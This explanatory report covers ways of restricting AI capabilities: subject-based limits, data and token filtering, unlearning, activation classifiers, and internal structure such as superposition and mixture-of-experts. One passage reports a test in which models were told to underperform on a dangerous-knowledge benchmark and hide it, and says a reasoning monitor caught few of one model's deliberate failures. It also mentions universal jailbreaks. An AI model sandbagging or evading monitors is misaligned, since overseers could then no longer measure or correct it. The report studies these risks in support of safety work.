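# Restricting AI capabilities by subject category or by the model's own representations

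## What a capability restriction is and where it is applied

A capability restriction is a measure intended to make an AI model unable to do a class of tasks, regardless of the model's goals or its user's. Developers of large language models mostly restrict skills that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and they usually define each restriction by a human subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. However, a neural network may not organise its knowledge by these subjects. If it stores and combines knowledge differently, a restriction defined by subject may remove too much, leave the dangerous skill within reach, or do both. This raises the question of whether developers could instead base restrictions on how the model itself organises knowledge, and whether that would be any better.

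Some vocabulary first. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training the network predicts the next token of a document, over and over, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the predictions improve. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

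$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that knows virology has a lower loss on virology papers than one that does not, so researchers use loss as a cheap stand-in for knowledge.

While the network processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. A representation is the pattern in these numbers that encodes something about the input. A feature is a direction or pattern in these numbers that responds to one recognisable property, such as the text being in French or a line of code handling a password.

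### Ability, motive and refusal

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither giving a model good motives nor training it to refuse is enough, and that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment (the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values). Alignment depends on context, since an explanation that suits a lecture may be a crime elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as teaching exercises. They define a capability limit as one that holds in every context, so detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal would be off limits even to a real professor.

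A further weakness of refusals is that a model that refuses still has the skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8 percent of a fixed set of adversarial prompts on high-risk biology, while the newer GPT-6 Astra withstood 97.3 percent. Automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the low figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but it shows how much a refusal rate depends on who is attacking. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind likely has some universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many forbidden requests without redesign).

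Danger can come from the model's motives as well as the user's. OpenAI also plans for Astra taking a harmful cyber action that nobody asked for, and a developer can rule that out by inspecting the model's intentions only if those intentions are visible. In one test, OpenAI told its models to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to evade detection. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. Because the testers gave the instruction, the result is evidence that Astra can hide deliberate failures, but not that it would do so without being told to.

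Restricting a capability can also block its legitimate uses. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A model with this knowledge and good motives can refuse to help with weapons and still help a vaccine maker, but a model without the knowledge cannot help with either. The case for a restriction is therefore strongest where the possible harm is very large, or where the developer will not control who runs the model, as when it publishes the parameters and anyone can train the refusals away.

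### Four places to act

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the available methods into three layers: data, learning and the deployed system. The learning layer can usefully be split in two, because changing a network's parameters differs from intervening in its activity while it runs.

The restriction applied earliest in a model's development is data filtering, in which developers leave chosen documents or tokens out of training. Siddiqui and colleagues stress that this works only if the filter finds almost every relevant item. A filter that catches 95 percent of a million relevant documents leaves 50,000 for the model to learn from. Tracing a capability back to the documents that produce it is also an unsolved research problem, and if the model learns the capability anyway, the developer has to pay for another training run.

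Restrictions can also be applied to the model's parameters. Refusal training does this, and so does reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model towards the answers they prefer. Both mostly change what the model does with a skill it keeps. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge or skills from a trained model. Roland and colleagues instead intervene during training, gathering each sensitive subject in a small block of parameters that an operator can later switch off. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, methods that change parameters, unlike filtering, often still work when the collection of unwanted material is incomplete, provided that what is in it really belongs there.

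An intervention in internal activity takes place while the model is running and leaves its parameters unchanged. Engineers can push the activity along a feature or subtract the feature from it, which researchers call steering. They can also monitor the activity without changing it. OpenAI does this on Astra with activation classifiers, small detectors that look for patterns suggesting that the model is about to produce harmful content. When a detector fires, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and the answer then resumes or stops. OpenAI has to train new detectors for each model because activity patterns differ between models.

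The last place a restriction can be applied is the model's inputs and outputs. For Astra, a fast topical classifier detects whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about the text, classifies it within a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Such a filter restricts the deployed system without changing the network, so the underlying model remains as capable as before.

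OpenAI's figures for Astra show that safeguards can restrict access to a skill the model still has. Under standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of test tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's Daybreak program for vetted security defenders, it completed 92 percent. Anthropic takes a similar approach. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

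A restriction can either suppress a skill or remove it. Siddiqui and colleagues classify most methods that train on examples of good behaviour as suppression. Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove the skill, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning can also leave traces from which the skill returns. A low test score is not enough to tell whether a skill has been suppressed or removed. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on WMDP, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent even though no skill had been removed.

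### What a limit covers and where it takes hold

Every restriction has a specification and an implementation, which are easy to confuse. The specification consists of the terms someone uses to define the restriction's scope, and the implementation is where the restriction acts. The two can vary independently. With "virology" as the specification, for example, a developer can filter virology papers out of the data, unlearn the subject afterwards, watch the model's activity for signs of it, or block questions about it.

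OpenAI's activation classifiers operate on the network's internal activity, but the restriction they apply is specified in human terms. People decided what counts as harmful content, as they would for a keyword filter, and the developer tunes the classifiers to match that decision.

Three combinations matter here.

- A human subject enforced from outside. The topical classifier is the plain example: people name the subject, and the barrier stands between the network and the user.
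- A human subject enforced inside the network. People still name the subject, but through filtered data, unlearning or a removable block of parameters they try to bring it about that the network itself lacks the skill.
- A division found in the network itself. Researchers look for groupings that the network has formed, such as features that tend to become active together or parameters that do the same work, and they restrict one of those. This is a native bound, a restriction whose extent someone states in terms of the model's own parameters, features or groupings, whether or not any human subject matches it.

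Refusal training fits awkwardly into this scheme because it acts inside the network but, like a filter, leaves the capability in place.

A hypothetical case shows how a native bound differs from the other two. Suppose a model uses one group of features to track how a program overwrites its own memory, and needs that group both to fix ordinary bugs and to write exploits. A restriction on "cybersecurity" draws a distinction between these tasks that has no counterpart in the network. A native bound would restrict the group as a unit, which follows a real structure in the model but may block ordinary debugging along with exploits. A native bound changes the terms in which people state the extent of a limit, but they still have to judge which groups are dangerous.

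### Limits stated as subjects

Developers currently restrict capabilities almost entirely by subject. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework sets High and Critical thresholds within categories that include "Cybersecurity" and "Biological and Chemical". A third category, "AI Self-Improvement", is less like an academic subject. Anthropic (2026) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, in its Transparency Hub. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Mythos 5.1, the higher threshold concerns whether a model lets a well-resourced team do without extremely specialised experts.

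| Developer and threshold | Condition | Finding in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Biological and Chemical, High | Meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats | OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High |
| OpenAI, Biological and Chemical, Critical | Help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completion of the full engineering cycle without human intervention | Astra falls short |
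| OpenAI, Cybersecurity, Critical | Working exploits for unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention; or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Astra meets it, the first OpenAI model to do so |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help to someone with a basic technical background in making known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having it |
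| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replacement of the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon | Opus 5.5 falls short |

The conditions are much narrower than the subjects. Most specify a kind of person and a task, and a model could have extensive knowledge of biology without meeting any of the four conditions that concern biological and chemical threats. The resulting safeguards are broader than the conditions. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5.5 also limit access to biology research capabilities that have both good and harmful uses. OpenAI restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory-virus experiment, which many legitimate laboratories need, and runs separate access programs for vetted users in biology and in cybersecurity.

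The categories also rest on assumptions about which capabilities go together. OpenAI groups chemistry and biology in one category. Because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, it prioritizes biological tests and treats their results as indicators for the whole category. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it doesn't establish whether a model's skill in chemistry rises and falls with its skill in biology.

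Developers sometimes restrict only part of a subject. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this Anthropic model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, while filters block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that people run. The reasoning is that checking source code is routine in software development, whereas searching binaries is more often an attacker's technique. This limit is much narrower than a ban on all cybersecurity work, but it is still based on a distinction between human tasks, which may not match any difference in how the network processes the two kinds of file.

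### Measuring a restriction

To build or test a restriction inside a network, researchers need a forget set, which contains examples of material to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of material to keep. The adjacent set is the part of the retain set closest to the forget set. If the forget set holds papers on making viruses spread more easily, the adjacent set might hold papers on vaccines and immunology, while the rest of the retain set covers subjects from cooking to contract law. Roland and colleagues use the terms slightly differently, putting general text in a separate "core" set and reserving "retain" for the specialist subjects that a particular user is allowed to access.

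The adjacent set needs its own name because average performance across everything the model should retain can hide damage to that set. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of unlearning partly as preserving the model's performance on tasks unrelated to the forget set. Because immunology is related to virology, a method that removes virology could meet that requirement and still ruin the model for immunologists.

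Loss on each set is the obvious thing to measure, but raw losses are hard to compare. A rise of 0.2 may be trivial on one dataset and enormous on another, and late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training compute. They train an ordinary baseline model $B$ on all the data and, for each dataset $D$, fit a smoothly falling curve $L_D(s)$ that gives the baseline's loss at training step $s$. Read backwards, the curve gives the step $L_D^{-1}(\ell)$ at which the baseline had loss $\ell$. The compute ratio of a restricted model $M$ is then

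$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(B, D)\big)}.$$

The numerator is the step at which the baseline passed the restricted model's loss, and the denominator is the step at which the baseline finished training. For example, if the baseline trained for 20,000 steps and passed the restricted model's loss on virology papers at step 2,000, the ratio is 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.1, which amounts to a tenfold slowdown in virology. An ideal restriction would score at least 1 on everything kept and 0 on the forget set.

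The tenfold slowdown can correspond to a rise in loss that looks modest. If loss fell in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$ (an exponent picked only for illustration), the loss at step 2,000 would be $10^{0.1} \approx 1.26$ times the final loss, a rise of about a quarter.

However, the slowdown ratio is based on the training compute needed to match the model's predictions, and doesn't directly measure how long an attacker would need. Loss on virology papers also averages over citations, grammar and routine descriptions of method, so a model could predict these papers poorly overall and still accurately reproduce the one protocol that matters. A ratio of zero is not a realistic target, either. When Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories but left out those about a deadline, its ratio on that category was still 0.65, presumably because it had learned most of the English it needed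 from the other stories.

Roland and colleagues add a second measurement to distinguish removal from suppression. They train the restricted model briefly on a small sample of the forbidden material (512 sequences, or about half a million tokens, in their tests on real scientific text and code), keep the version with the lowest loss and compute the ratio again. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 would mean the restriction had mostly hidden the skill, while a rise to only 0.15 would suggest removal, at least against an attacker with so little data and compute. They expect that substantially more of either would bring partial recovery even in a model that never saw the material in its original training.

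## What a subject label picks out: text, knowledge, skill or harm

Each of these measurements needs a forget set, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. A subject name leaves that decision open, because "biology" can mean at least four things. It can mean text, such as every web page that mentions a virus. It can mean knowledge, such as which viruses can carry a gene into a cell that isn't dividing. It can mean skill, such as working out why a batch of cultured virus died. Or it can mean harm, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, which is usually why the developer wanted a restriction. Developers who worry about harm often filter text and test for knowledge, since both are much easier to identify.

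Text on a topic need not contain any knowledge of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text related to biological threats, and it removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that organisers had cancelled because of COVID-19. The article contains no virology. Knowledge can also come from text on another topic. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that contained occasional scraps of French. A filter that sorted whole documents by language would probably have kept most of those documents.

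Knowledge also differs from skill. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test, uses multiple-choice questions about facts, but O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools. Some kinds of text also seem to build skill better than others. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), a study of which web documents make good training data, found that documents applying a procedure were more valuable than purely factual ones, particularly for reasoning and mathematics. Two documents on the same subject can therefore add different amounts to a model's abilities.

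Skill and harm are the hardest to separate, because often only the purpose differs. WMDP-Bio includes a question about which virus can carry a gene into a non-dividing cell, but gene therapists need the answer too.

### A filter for biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that was never trained on certain text would continue to lack the knowledge in it even when an attacker had the model's parameters. They tried to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous work, rather than knowledge of how to build a weapon. WMDP-Bio defines proxy knowledge through questions on six topics, including virology that can be used for good or harm, the history of bioweapons, and methods for rebuilding viruses from genetic material.

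The filter starts with a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues built it from papers collected for WMDP, of which 24,453 contained proxy knowledge and 66,360 covered general biology. They took 15,231 of the proxy papers and had a language model extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. They then had the model check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own, and dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some are expected, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but the list also contains "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly". The filter flags any document with at least two of the terms. In tests this caught 98 percent of proxy documents, but only 44 to 58 percent of the flagged documents were proxy documents.

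A trained classifier can then review whatever the blocklist flags. The researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on about 198,000 examples of proxy and other documents. Most of their examples were scientific papers, so they also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, hoping the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in another form. The classifier scores each document, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold.

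How much text counts as "biothreat" depends heavily on the filter and its threshold. In the final phase of training, which used a mixture rich in academic papers, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 percent of documents. Adding the classifier at the researchers' usual threshold of 0.0105 reduced this to 4.96 percent, and a threshold of 0.5 reduced it to 2.02 percent. The meaning of "biothreat" does not determine which of these shares is right.

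O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 percent, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the options together. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score 25 percent on either version.

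| Filter in main training / final phase | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Answers scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist / blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier / the same | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
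| Blocklist and classifier / blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

When the answers are scored separately, the filtered models do no better than chance. On multiple choice they keep between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of that may come from general biology that helps a model eliminate wrong options, and some from test-taking tricks that survived the clean-up. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the drop. A filtered model and the unfiltered one both improved by about two points after extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, so the gap remained.

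The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. The researchers trained them on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by existing methods applied after training. They concede that 10,000 steps is not many and that an attacker who can train for 100 steps can probably train for more. They think a lack of good data may limit attackers more, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

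However, filtering did not remove the ability to use biological information. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that O'Brien and colleagues wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models had lost facts, but they could still read a technical abstract and draw conclusions from it. This ability matters if the model can search the web, though a person who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model.

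Some harms don't depend on specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Compared with unfiltered models, these were only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples. The researchers suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not against tendencies that don't require such knowledge, such as rudeness or eagerness to comply. This explanation fits the results but is still a hypothesis, since the models had only 1.7 billion parameters.

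The filter wrongly removed many documents besides the basketball article. In random samples, the researchers found a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. They think most of the removals from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were mistakes. General test scores barely changed, so a model can evidently do without a lot of this kind of text.

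The effect on the biology closest to the target is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to test the biology they wanted to keep, and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. That was reasonable for a test of benign biology, but it excludes much of the closely related material, where collateral damage is most likely. They also say that they did not try to define the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable uses, and took performance on WMDP-Bio as their target instead.

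These results may not hold for every filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites one implementation that was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's models with published parameters, and concludes that a filter's details may matter a good deal.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents separates subjects poorly because one document can cover several. A history of a war may contain two paragraphs on typhus, and a document filter must either keep those paragraphs or remove the whole history. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Models small enough for them to train show no measurable skill at anything truly dangerous, so they used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational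 web pages.

They tried two ways of filtering a token. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but receives no training signal for predicting them. If $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, training minimises a loss proportional to

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The model may still learn something about medical words when they appear as context for other words. Removal prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a blank placeholder, but the surrounding sentences then have gaps.

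Medical text is scattered across many documents, so filtering by token is more precise than filtering by document. About 77 percent of the documents contained some medical tokens, but a document classifier flagged only 18 percent as medical. Only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so removing those documents whole would discard as much other text as medical text, and it would miss the medical fragments in the remaining documents. When Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters of varying strictness, token filtering consistently produced a lower loss on biology than document filtering for the same loss on medicine.

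For the largest models, token removal slowed medical learning more than 7,000-fold, measured in compute, while document filtering slowed it around 30-fold. The slowdown grew with model size.

The 7,000-fold figure is better read as a rough magnitude than as a measurement. Rathi and Radford compared separately trained models of different sizes and estimated the slowdown from a line through the unfiltered ones. Their largest model has about 30 times the parameters of the smallest and, if the training data grew in proportion, used about 900 times the compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then correspond to less compute than the smallest unfiltered model used, so the estimate would depend on extending the line past that model. The advantage over document filtering is so large that this hardly affects the comparison.

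Loss makes a method that acts directly on it look more effective than it is, so the researchers also asked the 1.8-billion-parameter models ordinary questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. On questions typical of what people search for, the models trained with token filtering were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered one. When asked how adults get botulism, one model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. It could apparently still produce the form of an answer about a social problem, but without any medical content.

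Scores on science outside biomedicine and on non-science subjects did not fall. Scores on biology, which is close to medicine, fell slightly. Part of this drop follows from the definition of medicine, which Rathi and Radford based mostly on the topics in their medical tests. That definition includes human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics, which a biology student would also expect to study, but leaves out epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy, which a doctor would expect it to include.

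Token removal was also harder to undo by retraining than RMU, a method that unlearns a subject by scrambling a trained model's representations of it. An attacker with the parameters of the largest models needed 13 times as many medical tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU. Starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective.

### Deciding which tokens are medical

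To filter tokens, Rathi and Radford needed a label for each token, but none existed. They got the labels from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

A language model wrote a short description of what each feature responds to, and another judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their mean. They required two because features for general health also respond to ordinary biochemistry. They then extended each label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature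 was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" can therefore count as medical, whereas a keyword filter would catch only "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the autoencoder to label a sample and trained a far smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier has to read text in both directions, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the deciding clue can come after it. They trained one small model to read forwards and another to read backwards, and combined their representations. The final version scored 0.894 on F1, which combines the share of medical tokens the classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model.

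Like OpenAI's activation classifiers, this procedure applies a human category through a network's internal activity, so it doesn't produce a native bound. The features also come from Gemma rather than from the model being restricted. They weren't essential, since the filters were only somewhat worse when Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents. Gemma's later layers did have better features for the task, which is relevant to how networks divide subjects. The researchers suspect that the difference between medicine and biology becomes clearer as the network processes a text.

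Better labels cannot settle cases where the category is unclear. Rathi and Radford printed several randomly chosen passages to illustrate their labels and the classifier's predictions. One describes an epidemic model and compares vaccines that differ in efficacy and arrival date. Their definition of medicine includes immunology but excludes epidemiology, so a sentence about how a vaccine affects the infection rate could count as medical or non-medical. Another passage promotes hydroponic farming and mentions in passing that a sterile growing environment keeps *E. coli* and salmonella off the vegetables. The pathogens' names are medical vocabulary, but the passage is about growing food with little water.

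A passage about cheese explains that cheesemakers spray mould spores on the rind and keep the room humid so that the mould will grow. This isn't medicine, but it teaches a little about cultivating a microorganism. Another passage in the sample, a news item about the spread of the skin disease leishmaniasis in Syria, does not. A filter for medical text would remove the news item and keep the cheese passage, while a filter for skill in growing microbes might do the opposite.

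### Text about a skill and text that teaches it

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they trained their classifier to find tokens relevant to medical knowledge, although they wanted to remove whatever makes a model better at medical tasks. If $A$ is the set of tokens about medicine and $B$ is the set that improves medical skill, the filter removes an approximation of $A$. It therefore discards tokens outside $B$ for no benefit, and leaves tokens that are in $B$ but not in $A$ in the training data, where they still improve the skill. A token can strongly influence a skill without mentioning the subject, and the researchers expect that a topical classifier would miss some of these tokens.

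The overlap must be large for medicine, or token filtering could not have worked so well. But the tests are weighted towards $A$, because medical papers and exams mostly measure whether a model knows what medical text contains. They are a better check on removing knowledge than on removing skill. Rathi and Radford similarly complain that many of the tests available across the field measure knowledge rather than capability. A skill such as finding flaws in software, which draws heavily on general programming, could have a much larger share of $B$ outside $A$.

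$B$ is hard to find directly, partly because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes, training data rarely comes with any indication of the capability it supports. A textbook passage may combine definitions, a derivation and a worked example without setting the reader any task. Even facts are hard to trace to their sources. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing the documents that search methods identified as relevant to particular facts suppressed learning of those facts but didn't end it. The paper also cites evidence that methods for estimating a document's influence can give high scores to documents that don't state the fact. Those estimates may be wrong, or the documents may have helped the model learn the fact.

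The definition of $B$ is also ambiguous. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of influence. Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's score on some skill, given its parameters $\theta$. Influence can mean how much the score would change if training had left out document $z$, which is $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$. It can also mean how fast the score changes as the document's weight, $1+\varepsilon$, increases slightly from 1, which is the derivative $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. Or it can mean how much the score changes when another mixture $w'$ replaces the whole mixture of training data $w$, which is $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$.

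The answers can disagree. If two documents explain the same laboratory technique, removing either one alone changes almost nothing, but removing both could eliminate the skill. A developer who tested each document separately would conclude that neither belonged in $B$. Influence also depends on timing, since a document that helped form a skill early in training may add little once the model has the skill. Filtering out a whole subject is closest to changing the data mixture, so estimates for single documents do not reliably predict its effect.

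Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by measured influence as a possible next step, and *Concept Influence* (2026) tries a version of this on fine-tuning data. Rathi and Radford also mention gradient routing, a training method that aims to concentrate what a network learns about a subject in chosen parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

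### What a filtered model can still tell apart

A developer may want a model that lacks medical knowledge to still recognise medical questions, if only to decline them. Rathi and Radford used linear probes to test whether filtered models can recognise medical text. These probes are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. Small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at separating medical tokens from others, but the gap closed as the models grew. They also trained the largest models to decline health questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal then declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals.

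The model knows almost no medicine, but Rathi and Radford argue that it only has to separate tokens it learned to predict from tokens it didn't, and that unfamiliarity is easy to detect.

If that is right, such a model should do badly at distinctions within medicine, where everything is unfamiliar. The researchers tested this by training probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than both unfiltered models and models trained with document filtering. The researchers tested only models with 61 million parameters. On the coarser distinction, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models closed as the models got larger, and this gap might too.

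For now, the result counts against filtering out a broad subject and adding finer distinctions later. Suppose a developer filters medicine out of the training data, then wants the model to refuse questions about infectious disease but attempt those about neurology. The model would know little about neurology, and its representations might not separate the two kinds of question reliably enough for selective refusal. The developer would have to make the distinction before training, by filtering out infectious disease and keeping neurology.

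But a narrower filter needs more accurate labels, and neighbouring subfields are probably harder to label correctly than medicine as a whole. Rathi and Radford's best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 percent of tokens, and when they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in error made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering aggressively enough to remove nearly all the forbidden text, and using a larger model to learn the permitted material from what remains. But the filter then also removes text outside the intended category, and at any given size the model gets worse at everything else.

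Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for information that has both good and harmful uses. They propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. Since filtering has most of its effect early in training, they expect that a developer could make the full model by adding the missing material back to the filtered one fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find this expensive.

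## How far a network's internal divisions follow human subjects

A developer who filters training data sets the boundaries of a subject before the network has any internal organisation. Removing a subject from a trained network, however, can only be as clean as the divisions that already exist there. Researchers often report that networks separate subjects, but this can mean any of three things.

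- The subject is readable: someone can tell from the network's activity whether a text is about it.
- The subject has its own components: the model relies on an identifiable set of neurons (the individual units whose outputs make up a layer's activity) or other parts for that subject, and on a largely different set for other subjects.
- The subject is separable: removing its components takes away the model's ability in that subject and nothing else.

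A linear probe is enough to show that a subject is readable. To show that the subject has its own components, a researcher has to switch them off and check that the skill disappears. A clean restriction is possible only if the subject is also separable, and showing that requires further tests of everything the developer wanted to keep, especially the adjacent set.

A probe can read a subject from a network's activity even when the network has no components specific to that subject. Similarly, an engineer could probably tell from a processor's electrical activity whether it was running a chess program or a tax program, even though the same circuits run both. Vocabulary alone makes many subjects readable, since a probe can identify medical text largely from a network's response to words like "catheter". In an extreme case, Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models recognised medical text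 while knowing almost no medicine.

A subject isn't necessarily separable just because it has its own components. The neurons that a model relies on for programming may also track brackets or the order of steps in an argument, and algebra or legal drafting may need some of the same neurons.

### More features than dimensions

One reason for such sharing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Herbst, Wermter and Lee explain in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) that this makes individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

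Take a layer with only two neurons that has to represent three subjects: viruses, baking and contracts. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v = (1,\,0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

A later layer can read all three subjects from two neurons. For each subject, it takes the dot product of the activity with that subject's direction and ignores negative results. A text about baking produces the activity $b$, whose product with $b$ is 1 and with each of the other two directions is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the layer detects only baking, at full strength.

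This works less well when two subjects occur together. A bakery's supply contract produces $b + c = (-1, 0)$, and the later layer then detects baking and contracts at half strength each. If such texts are rare, this hurts the network's performance only slightly.

Suppose a developer wants to remove viruses and switches off the first neuron, the only one that viruses use. The network no longer detects viruses, but baking shrinks to $(0, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, which the later layer detects at three-quarters strength. The bakery's contract becomes $(0, 0)$, so the network detects neither of its subjects. A developer who tested baking texts and contracts separately would find a modest loss but miss the complete loss in texts that combine the two.

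Real layers have thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere much less than these do. Researchers have to measure how much two particular subjects interfere.

### Whether experts specialise by subject

Mixture-of-experts models offer the clearest test, because part of their internal division is explicit. Where an ordinary network has one block of neurons in a layer, these models have many, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for the activity $x$, the layer's output is

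$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where the weight $g_i(x)$ is zero for every expert that the router didn't pick. Engineers adopted this design to save computation, and they usually leave the division of labour to training. A researcher can therefore count which experts process biology papers and which process philosophy.

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Mixtral 8x7B, compared how the model used its experts on text from different subjects. The model has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two of them per token. In the first, middle and last layers, each expert's share of the tokens was very similar for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers written in the typesetting language LaTeX. Only a collection of mathematics problems gave slightly different shares, probably because a computer program had generated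 the problems and their language was narrow. Syntax had a more visible effect, and the word "self" in Python code, for example, often went through the same expert.

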